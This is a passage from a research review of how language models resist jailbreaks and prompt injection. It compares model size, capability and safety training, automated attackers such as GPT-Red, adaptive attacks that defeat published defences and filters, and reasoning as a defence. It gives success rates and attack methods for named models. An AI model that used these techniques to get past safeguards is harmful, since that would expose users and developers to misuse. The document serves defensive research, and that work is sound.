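| 3 billion | 13.4 (98%) | 33.9 (97%) | 173.7 (81%) |
| 7 billion | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. Much of that increase comes from the compute per step, since the largest model has 14 times as many parameters. The success rates after ten steps don't depend on the compute per step, so they are still evidence that size gave some protection against the gradient attack. Size gave almost none against the other two attacks, which also take less compute and don't require the target's weights.

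Ehghaghi and colleagues counted all 200 requests, including any that a model would have answered without an attack. Some of the larger models' advantage could therefore come from refusing more often even when not attacked.

An attacker can also avoid the extra compute needed to attack a large model by developing the attack on a different one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this against Qwen3-8B, the gradient attack worked 15% of the time. That rate is low, but the attacker doesn't need the target's weights.

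Size didn't consistently help reward models either. Tamber and colleagues tested three from the same series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As far as they know, none had adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and inserted sentences fooled the larger models more often. Size wasn't the only difference, since the largest model started from Llama 3.1 and the other two from Llama 3.2.

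Three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Even if size had no effect, robustness would increase with size across three models one time in six by chance. The largest reward model is only eight times the size of the smallest, and in the Pythia tests random variation in training could sometimes outweigh a tenfold difference in size. The disappointing result for the largest reward model may therefore be weak evidence about the effect of size, as a good result would also have been.

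Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 prompts to each of seven chatbots of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five developers. The attacks tended to succeed less often against larger models, but the rank correlation of −0.64 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size doesn't predict robustness, but seven models are too few to establish that. Even a correlation of −0.7 wouldn't have been significant at the usual 5% level. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.2, so the results are compatible with a strong benefit from size and with no benefit at all.

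The ranking of the models also depends on the judge. Niloy and Rahaman's main judge was Phi-4, one of the seven models under test. They haven't yet validated its verdicts against human labels, and a non-expert who made a preliminary check found much lower rates of harm than Phi-4 did. Mistral-7B was the easiest model to attack by Phi-4's verdicts, but Llama-3.1-8B was the easiest according to a simpler judge that looked for refusal phrases. Most of the successes were partial, and Phi-4 rated only 2.6% of all answers as fully harmful. Still, some of the differences between models are much too large for size to explain. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are about the same size, but by Phi-4's verdicts the attacks worked 62% of the time on Mistral-7B and 29% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B.

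## Does capability or safety effort explain which language models resist attack?

Commercial chatbots differ in safety training and filters as well as size, and researchers disagree about how much of their resistance to attack comes from general capability. When Panfilov and colleagues had language models attack each other, the targets' scores on a general exam accounted for 83% of the variation in how vulnerable they were (R² = 0.83). When the UK AI Security Institute used human-written attacks and a different exam, the figure was 9.7%.

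### Models attacking models

Safety-trained models tend to refuse to attack other models, so Panfilov and colleagues first removed the refusals from 22 open models with a short round of extra training. They then tested these attackers against 29 targets, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker tried to get its target to help with 50 harmful requests from a standard test set, with up to 25 tries per request. In three of the four attack methods, the attacker could read the target's replies and revise its approach. For each pairing, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

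Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subject areas. An attacking model's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score. Scores in psychology and other social sciences predicted success better than scores in chemistry or engineering. They speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion.

The strongest attacker scored 62%. Targets became slightly harder to break as their own scores approached that level, and much harder once they exceeded it. The R² of 0.83 comes from this comparison, which excludes four early Llama models that were far harder to break than expected from their scores.

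### The capability-gap curve

A difference of five points means more near the top of an exam than in the middle, so Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap with a transformation that stretches both ends of the scale:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

They then fitted a line for each target. The median line, again without the four early Llama models, is

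logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If attacker and target have the same score, the gap is zero and the success rate is 31%. The table shows the formula's results for the strongest attacking model and for a human attacker, who Panfilov and colleagues assume would score 89.8%.

| Target's exam score | Success rate of the strongest model (62%) | Success rate of a human (89.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68% | 98% |
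| 62% | 31% | 89% |
| 80% | 9% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 2% | 31% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 11% |

This is the basis of their forecast that people will find jailbreaking steadily harder. The forecast treats a human red-teamer as a language model with a high exam score and 25 tries, and it assumes that today's automated methods are representative of human attacks. It also depends on very small differences between top exam scores. If the target's score rose from 95% to 99%, the human success rate would fall from 11% to below 1%, but a few faulty exam questions could hide that four-point difference.

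The line fits less well at large gaps. At a gap of −3.5 it gives a success rate of about 0.1%, but Panfilov and colleagues report only that success rates beyond that point were at most 20%. Better attacks would shift the line, because the most successful of the four methods kept working at gaps where the others mostly failed.

### What the exam score stands in for

More capable attackers seem to break the same target more often. The evidence for this is strong because each line describes a single target, so the target's safety training and everything else about it stay the same while the attacker changes.

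The evidence about targets is weaker, because targets with different exam scores also had different safety training. Panfilov and colleagues describe a target's defensive ability as the extent of its safety tuning, and use the exam score as a proxy for it. Because newer models tend to have both higher scores and better safety training, a high R² can't show which of the two protects them.

The best evidence for capability comes from models in the same family. The Qwen2.5 models range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and probably had similar safety training. A single curve fitted to that family also predicted results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI fairly well. An attacker needs a bigger advantage in capability to succeed as often against Llama 3 as against Qwen2.5, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to Llama 3's stronger safeguards.

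The four excluded models are Llama 2 in three sizes and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Llama-2-13B scores only 26% on the exam. Based on the median line, the strongest attacker would succeed 87% of the time against a model with that score, yet Llama-2-13B was among the more robust models in the study. Llama 2 models are known for refusing even some harmless requests, and the small Llama 3 model appears to have had adversarial training.

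Vicuna-13B has the same base model as Llama-2-13B and almost the same score, 27%, but it had very little safety tuning and is notably easier to break. Capability can't explain that difference. The test may have exaggerated it a little, since Panfilov and colleagues gave every target safety instructions written for Llama 2.

The R² of 0.83 was calculated without the four Llama models, where the mismatch between safety effort and capability was clearest. The remaining data therefore contain much less information about the effect of safety effort on its own. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so heavy safety tuning in one generation didn't carry over to the next.

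### Experts with more time

The Institute's figures come from its own red-teamers and a public competition. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The effort needed to find such a jailbreak had risen steeply for some systems. The Institute tested two leading models, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the second, a 40-fold increase. But the expert broke the first model with an attack that was already public and had to find a new one for the second. Blocking a few well-known attacks could therefore account for much of the increase.

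Davies reports that experts needed about 5 hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to get the same model to comply with other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Davies calls hours of work a rough measure, and the experts' skill and tools also improve over time.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long competition in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and got every model to break its rules on every type of task. Attacks hidden in material the agent read worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

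The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. Most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within ten attacks. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on the others too.

More capable models resisted these attacks slightly better on average, with striking exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have comparable capabilities but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scores much higher on benchmarks, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. The Institute's R² of 0.097 comes from the same competition, so it isn't an independent finding.

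### Why the two correlations differ

Part of the disagreement is probably statistical, because correlations usually look weaker over a narrower range. Height, for example, predicts who scores most in basketball less well among professionals than in the general population. Panfilov and colleagues tested targets ranging from a model that scores 17% on an exam where guessing gets about 11% to one of the best models of its time, while the competition included only models that were near the frontier when it took place.

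The competition also included few models. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, but with 19 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The result doesn't rule out a fairly strong relationship, though it makes it unlikely that the relationship for this kind of attack is as strong as the one Panfilov and colleagues found.

The attackers also differed. The automated attackers started over with each request, stopped after 25 tries, and all scored lower than the closed models they attacked. A person who finds a weakness can reuse it on the next request, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge. On their curve, a human attacker succeeds 64% of the time against a target that scores 80%, so it's unsurprising that experts with hours to spend broke every system.

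However, attackers' persistence can't explain the low R², which comes from replaying a fixed collection of attacks against all the models. Nobody kept working on the models that were harder to break. A more persistent attacker might have broken them all, or might have revealed differences in safety effort that the fixed attacks missed.

The tasks also differed. Panfilov and colleagues measured whether chatbots gave harmful answers, while many of the competition's attacks tried to make an agent misuse its tools. An agent has to be fairly competent to carry out an attacker's instructions, so a weak agent can seem safe because it fails at whatever it is asked to do. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that in the Qwen family, both usefulness and the risk from prompt injection rose sharply as models grew to medium size.

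### Filters outside the model

A developer can also make a chatbot harder to misuse by adding filters, without changing the chatbot. An input filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks the user's prompt and blocks it if it seems harmful. An output filter does the same with the answer. An attack then has to work on the chatbot and also get the prompt and the answer past the filters.

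*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends two further kinds of monitor. One reads the chatbot's private reasoning, which may reveal that it is about to help even when the final answer is in code. The other reads the network's internal activity while it writes. Text filters are easier to evade with disguised or indirect wording, so the paper advises developers to use several layers.

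Developers often build filters for one kind of misuse, which helps explain why protection varies so much between topics within one model. But effort may not be the whole explanation, since the Institute points out that topics with few harmless uses are easier to block without hindering ordinary users.

Filters may also explain some of the disagreement about capability. Panfilov and colleagues ran the open models themselves, with safety instructions but no filters, and tested requests covering many kinds of harm. The Institute's 40-fold increase concerns commercial systems and biological misuse, where companies have added the most protection. Most of the targets in the larger study lacked this protection.

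Models with published weights lose this protection, and their developers can't patch them afterwards. According to the summary of Davies's talk, these models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

Filters still depend partly on capability, because a filter has to interpret the text it screens. Even strong filters can be bypassed. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

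### Four developers, the same attacks

In July 2026 Timm and colleagues compared the flagship models of four companies under nearly identical conditions. They built attacks from combinations of 67 known techniques, with 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. The attacks sought help in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

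| Model | Successes among 1,000 random combinations | Successes among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs, including the $14,000 bound from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The red-teamer's combinations were far more successful than random ones but mostly exposed the same weak points. Automated graders missed about 24% of the successful answers in a sample checked by people, so the real totals may be higher. This probably doesn't affect the ranking, because the graders missed answers from Grok and Gemini at similar rates.

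These attacks were all fixed, and Timm and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Finding no successes in 1,000 random combinations suggests that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work, but it gives little indication of how long a determined expert would need to find one that does.

The leaderboard has no capability scores, but all four models were their companies' flagships. Differences in general ability therefore seem unlikely to explain the 50-fold difference in cost between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two most resistant models. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed its filters with a model in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced similar layers that July.

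*aiXamine* (2026) is a more direct check on the capability-gap curve because it uses one of the four attack methods that Panfilov and colleagues used. On its 0-to-100 scale, where higher is safer, Qwen3.5-27B scored 99, Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 75, Grok 4 scored 23 and Gemini 3 scored 20. If these scores are the percentage of attacks that failed, the attack worked 1% of the time on Qwen3.5-27B and 80% on Gemini 3.

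Capability alone can't plausibly produce that difference. If Qwen3.5-27B scored 90% on MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 would have to score about 22%, the level of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna from 2023, for the median line to give both success rates against the same attacker. Qwen3.5-27B is an open model with only 27 billion parameters, so a model needs neither great size nor a company's private filters to do well against this attack.

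Newer models from the same company scored higher. OpenAI's score rose from 5 for GPT-4o to 75 for GPT-5, Anthropic's from 41 for Claude 3.5 to 96 for Claude 4.5, and xAI's from 0 for Grok 3 to 38 for Grok 4.1. Either capability or safety effort could explain these improvements, since the newer models were more capable and probably also had better safety training.

### Newer models without better protection

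DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to fit the effort view's prediction that a successor without new safeguards is no harder to break. FAR.AI found in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attackers got past the model's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged.

Grok is a more informative case because its protection improved in only one area. Using the red-teamer's combinations, Timm and colleagues found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many or more. A general improvement in judgement should have helped in all five areas, so a targeted change to the biological safeguards fits the results better, though they couldn't see what the company had changed.

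The same comparison isn't possible for the strongest models, because this test found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The newer models may be much harder for an adaptive attacker to break, or no harder at all.

More recent models have continued to improve on some tests. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of a single jailbreak attempt on chemical weapons succeeding at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon after about 12 attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra after about 49. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban an account that keeps trying.

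Among leading commercial models, safety effort explains the large differences in resistance better than capability does. The evidence is less clear for models that are far apart in ability. A very weak model may not interpret a disguised request well enough to detect the harm, and Panfilov and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 suggest that resistance improves with capability across a wide range of ability.

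### A comparison that would separate them

Comparing Llama 2 with Vicuna comes close to the right test of safety effort, because the two models have nearly equal capability but very different safety training. No published comparison of leading models isolates the effect of capability as cleanly, because outsiders can't hold a company's safeguards constant while capability changes.

A developer could take several sizes of one model family and train two versions of each, one with light safety training and one with heavy. Automated attackers and human experts would develop new attacks for each version, with the same budget for each and without knowing which version they were attacking. The developer would count only requests that the model refused before the attack and could have answered competently without its safeguards. The developer would also repeat the safety training several times, since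 chance differences between training runs can be large.

The developer would first have to decide what counts as the same safety training. Giving every model the same examples might help the larger models more, as Howe and colleagues found for adversarial training. Spending the same share of each model's training compute on safety would also let the larger models see more examples or train on them for longer. If heavy safety training helped large models much more than small ones, capability and effort would each increase the other's effect, and no single percentage could describe how much each contributes.

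Companies could run a smaller test whenever they replace a model. Experts would attack the old and new models behind the same filters, then again with the filters off. Comparing the hours needed to break each model in each setup would show how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from the filters. To separate the effect of the new model's capability from that of its safety training, the company would also have to give the old model the new safety training.

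## Training language models against learned attackers at large scale

If safety effort explains most of the difference between leading models, a developer might make a model much more robust by using far more compute to defend it. Howe and colleagues compared Pythia models after adversarial training that used only 0.5% as much compute as pretraining. In 2026 OpenAI reported a much larger attempt, in which it trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, then trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks GPT-Red found.

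### Why training on known attacks fails

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero in tests with fixed or weak attacks.

For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to beat it. In one method, a language model proposes variations on the most promising attacks so far. In another, a language model learns to write attacks by reinforcement learning: it tries many attacks, and training reinforces the ones that succeed. The researchers also used gradient-based attacks and ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

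| How the defence works | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% for one, 100% for two |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | Up to 95% for one, above 80% for the other |

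Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, one of the trained models. An adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Nasr and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting, in which the model learns the attacks in the collection rather than what they have in common. In most machine-learning tasks, an overfitted model is still useful on familiar cases, but an attacker has no reason to use only familiar attacks.

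Human competitors did even better than the automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competitors collectively succeeded every time. The comparison is uneven because hundreds of people can try far more ideas than one search.

These results show that the defences can be broken, but not how much compute that takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of compute and didn't look for the smallest amount that would work. The defences were also fairly modest. Three only changed the prompt, and most of the filters were small classifiers.

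The researchers note that adversarial training has protected image classifiers only when it computes new attacks throughout training. Doing the same for language models requires an automated attacker that can keep finding new attacks, but until recently automated attackers were slow and usually worse than people.

### How GPT-Red and its opponents learn

GPT-Red works mainly on prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues trained it by repeating the following steps:

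1. The training program picks a task, such as researching a question on the web, and one of several defending models to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a single search result or email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises it. It can do this many times before it submits a final version.
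4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, and the attacker then gets a reward of zero.
5. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place, and a program or another language model scores both sides.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

The attacker earns a reward if its attack follows the rules and achieves the goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's task. If finishing the task weren't required, a defender could become perfectly safe by ignoring everything it reads, but it would be useless.

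Step 4 includes checks because an attacker under training will exploit any loophole in the exercise. A real outsider might control part of a web page but not the search tool that fetches it, so GPT-Red is allowed to alter only one tool result or a few unimportant files. In jailbreak exercises, the checks also reject an attack that already contains the harmful material and asks the defender to translate it, because the answer would give the attacker no new information.

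GPT-Red sometimes gets a full record of what the defender did after reading the attack, and often gets the probabilities the defender assigned to each token. Most outsiders wouldn't have this information, so GPT-Red should be a stronger opponent in training than an outsider with the same skill.

Wallace and colleagues made many of the attack exercises from tasks OpenAI already used to train its models, including web browsing, email, programming and operating a computer from screenshots. OpenAI can do the same with tasks it adds to teach new abilities.

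### Several defenders instead of one

Attackers trained against a single defender tended to repeat the same attacks, because reinforcement learning gives little reward for exploring once an attack works. When the defenders have different strengths, an attack that beats one may fail against the next, so the attacker does better by probing each one for its particular weaknesses.

To see whether this happened, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to adapt its attacks to each defender. KataGo, by contrast, faced only one current adversary at a time in its nine rounds of defence training.

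The final GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent commercial GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run, though they don't give the amount of compute.

GPT-Red became a very effective attacker. It attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. GPT-5.5, which could write only one attack and could not test it, was about as successful as the human competitors. GPT-Red, which could test its attacks, succeeded in far more scenarios. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. The researchers say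 people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. To test whether the protection carried over to new attacks, Wallace and colleagues sorted one set of attacks by how often each had succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each type of task, and all programming tasks, out of training.

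| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Stronger attacks or unfamiliar tasks | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| GPT-Red attacking in competition scenarios | The scenarios, and attacks written during the test | Less than 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Human-written attacks from the competition | Attacks by people | Resisted all of them |
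| A difficult class of direct attacks | Attacks from a separate, specialised attacker | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The grader recorded one success among the human-written attacks, but a person checked it and found the grader was wrong. Some of the other tests also contain grading errors and ambiguous cases, so even a perfect model might not score 100%.

The perfect score is the least informative result in the table because the human-written attacks were a fixed set from late 2025 that competitors had written against earlier models. The test with GPT-Red is harder because the attacker could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. That test also left out the commercial product's filters and other protections, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But the figure of less than 4% is an average over attempts, and a persistent attacker could have a much higher chance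 of succeeding at least once.

On the hardest held-out test, close to half the attacks may still have succeeded. The researchers had picked some of these attacks for their strength, so real attacks wouldn't necessarily succeed as often. But the result does show that GPT-5.6 hadn't learned a rule that covers every case, such as never following an instruction in material from a third party. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that robustness is still far from solved.

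### What caused the improvement

In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each successive model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. Each model was more capable than the last, but OpenAI had also been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2. Because at least these two things were changing at once, the decline doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

The attacker's capability relative to its targets also changed. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, so it was generally more capable than the older targets and probably less capable than GPT-5.6. Panfilov and colleagues found that attacks succeed less often as the attacker's capability advantage shrinks. Some of the decline might therefore have happened without any training on attacks, and none of it can be attributed specifically to model size.

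A smaller experiment gives better evidence for the effect of the training. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker. The first was an ordinary language model instructed to attack, the second was the same but could test its attacks on the defender, and the third learned alongside the defender. The defender became robust fastest, and ended up most robust, when trained against the attacker that was learning. Each run started from the same model, so neither its size nor its initial capability can explain the difference.

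GPT-5.6 also became more robust to the held-out attacks during its own training, while its size stayed the same. Other skills it learned in the same run may have contributed, but the two results together make it likely that training on attacks caused a good part of the improvement.

### The test that KataGo failed

In Go, each new version of KataGo beat the adversary it had just trained on, but at 4,096 visits the last version lost most of its games to an adversary that had trained further against it.

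GPT-5.6's best result against an automated attacker was resisting more than 96% of attacks from GPT-Red. This resembles KataGo's early success in each round. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could change its approach during the test but learned nothing lasting from it. Wallace and colleagues don't report training an attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, either from scratch or starting from GPT-Red.

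Their other experiments suggest that such an attacker would do better. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it became stronger against that defender and weaker against others. A specialist might therefore find weaknesses in GPT-5.6 that GPT-Red, a generalist, missed.

More training might also uncover new kinds of attack. The researchers noticed that simple attacks appeared early in training, while some of the stronger and more complex classes emerged only later. As in Go, weaknesses may remain even after an attacker stops improving.

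There are also reasons to expect a better outcome than in Go. GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from a much wider range of situations, and GPT-Red faced varied opponents, which discouraged it from repeating a single trick. Tseng and colleagues recommend this kind of variety for Go. But an attacker has far more freedom in text than on a Go board, and GPT-Red's attacks cover only part of what an attacker could write.

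OpenAI is well placed to run the missing test because it plans to keep training stronger attackers. It would need to train a new attacker against a fixed version of GPT-5.6 and record how much compute the attacker needed to reach a given success rate. Repeating this with models that differ only in their defence training would give the offence–defence slope, but successive commercial models also differ in other ways.

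Someone outside OpenAI would find this kind of training much harder. They would need a strong attacking model, a lot of compute and a huge number of queries to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI might notice. But people also find attacks without training a model, and others can then copy them with almost no effort. If training an attacker were the only way to find a new attack, GPT-5.6 would be much safer in practice, even with a slope below 1.

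### A smaller game with different rewards

Attackers and defenders can also learn together at a much smaller scale. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study that first appeared in December 2025, used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its method, AdvGame, deals with jailbreaks, whereas GPT-Red has been trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection.

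The attacker starts with a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing what it asks for. The defender should respond to harmful requests by steering towards a safe answer on a related subject, and should help with harmless ones. The attacker's goal is to get the defender to help with harmful requests and give evasive answers to harmless ones.

Paulus and colleagues use rewards that make the attacker concentrate on disguising harmful requests as harmless ones, or the reverse. They argue that a simpler design, which rewards the attacker whenever the defender gives a bad answer, makes the attacker's job too easy because it could win by getting the defender to produce gibberish. The defender can't win by refusing everything, since it would then fail on all the harmless requests.

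A third language model judges the answers. It picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them. The attacker and defender have separate weights. An earlier method used a single model for both roles, which Paulus and colleagues consider a mistake, since a model that can write harmful attacks on request is not a safe defender.

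By their account, the resulting defender was more helpful and harder to attack than before, and it withstood strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models. So the general method doesn't require a company's largest training runs. But a study of two small models can't show whether more compute would keep improving the defender.

Paulus and colleagues also show that an idealised version of their game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own. This result assumes that the defender can choose its answer to every possible prompt separately, so it doesn't guarantee that a real network will be robust. Under that assumption, the defender's best answer to each prompt doesn't depend on the attacker. A real network has to generalise from the prompts it meets in training, and the attacker is useful because it finds prompts on which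 the network generalises badly. If the attacker never explores some region of possible prompts, the defender may stay weak there. Idealised self-play in Go has a similar guarantee, but KataGo was still vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

The game also penalises the attacker for straying too far from ordinary language, so the defender doesn't learn to resist gibberish. Paulus and colleagues leave that to separate filters, which can detect gibberish because the text is so unlikely.

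### Models released since

Companies now publish more figures on prompt injection, which show that protection depends heavily on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that few attacks worked on GPT-5.6 directly through the chat, but more worked through tools and outside content. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI gave the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, a robustness score of 1.000 for connected services such as email and 0.910 for function calls, which let a model operate a developer's own software.

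Its successor, GPT-6 Sol, shows the same difference. OpenAI reported in October that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), so an indirect attack was a few hundred times more likely to succeed. Few attacks of either kind succeed, but an agent may read thousands of pages in a day, and any of them could contain an attack.

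The number of attempts can matter as much as the channel. VentureBeat described tests from the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which an attack on a restricted programming agent failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With the safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 99% by the 24th attempt. The slower rise suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, and that repeated attempts help little in those.

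Newer, more capable Claude models do better on some of these tests. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the June system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks in programming tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, but that its overall resistance to attacks on agents was broadly comparable to that of two earlier models.

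Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November and kept the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2. Both have the same general capability, so any difference in how easily someone can misuse them in these areas must come from the safeguards.

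On its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5%. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training techniques for robustness. The 59% suggests that GPT-5.6's large gains against prompt injection didn't bring equally strong protection against jailbreaks, though the tests differ too much to compare directly.

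OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance in its next generation of models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the system card summary quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, which Mowshowitz thinks solved only part of the problem. These were OpenAI's most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks, so greater capability was not enough to preserve the earlier gain. The regressions fit the effort view better than the scaling view, because a developer that changes a model's training may have to work on its robustness again.

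## More reasoning at run time as a defence

A developer who relies on adversarial training may have to repeat it whenever the model or the attacks change. Letting a model reason longer before it answers requires no retraining, and the operator can reserve the longest reasoning for the riskiest tasks. But the operator pays for the extra reasoning on every request, including the great majority that involve no attack.

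### How reasoning can stop an attack

Zaremba and colleagues show the reasoning of an OpenAI model during a failed attack. The prompt told the model to multiply 66 by 53 and to ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker had filled with multiplication problems that all had the answer 42. The model considered following the pattern and answering 42, but it went back to the instruction, concluded that the block didn't count, did the multiplication and answered 3,498.

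Longer reasoning lets a model reread its instructions, notice conflicts between them and check its answer before giving it. If an instruction is unclear, though, rereading it won't settle what it means. Reasoning can also fail if an attacker can influence it, for example by cutting it short.

### Attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini

In January 2025 Zaremba and colleagues tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at different levels of reasoning effort. They did no adversarial training for these tasks. Many of the tests used the same set-up as the example, with sums, multiplications or harder maths problems. The attacker tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. These goals are artificial, but they make it clear whether an attack worked.

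One attack filled the block with examples of the answer the attacker wanted. It succeeded more often with more examples, but for any fixed number, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In another test, the model answered questions using a web page that contained planted instructions, and longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. The researchers also used gradients to alter the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which an ordinary user can't do. Longer reasoning helped against nearly all versions of this attack, but a large enough alteration still often worked.

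Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They tried to make it break OpenAI's rules on subjects such as extremism and self-harm, and continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels.

| Measure | Lowest effort | Second level | Third level | Fourth level | Highest effort |
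|---|---|---|---|---|---|
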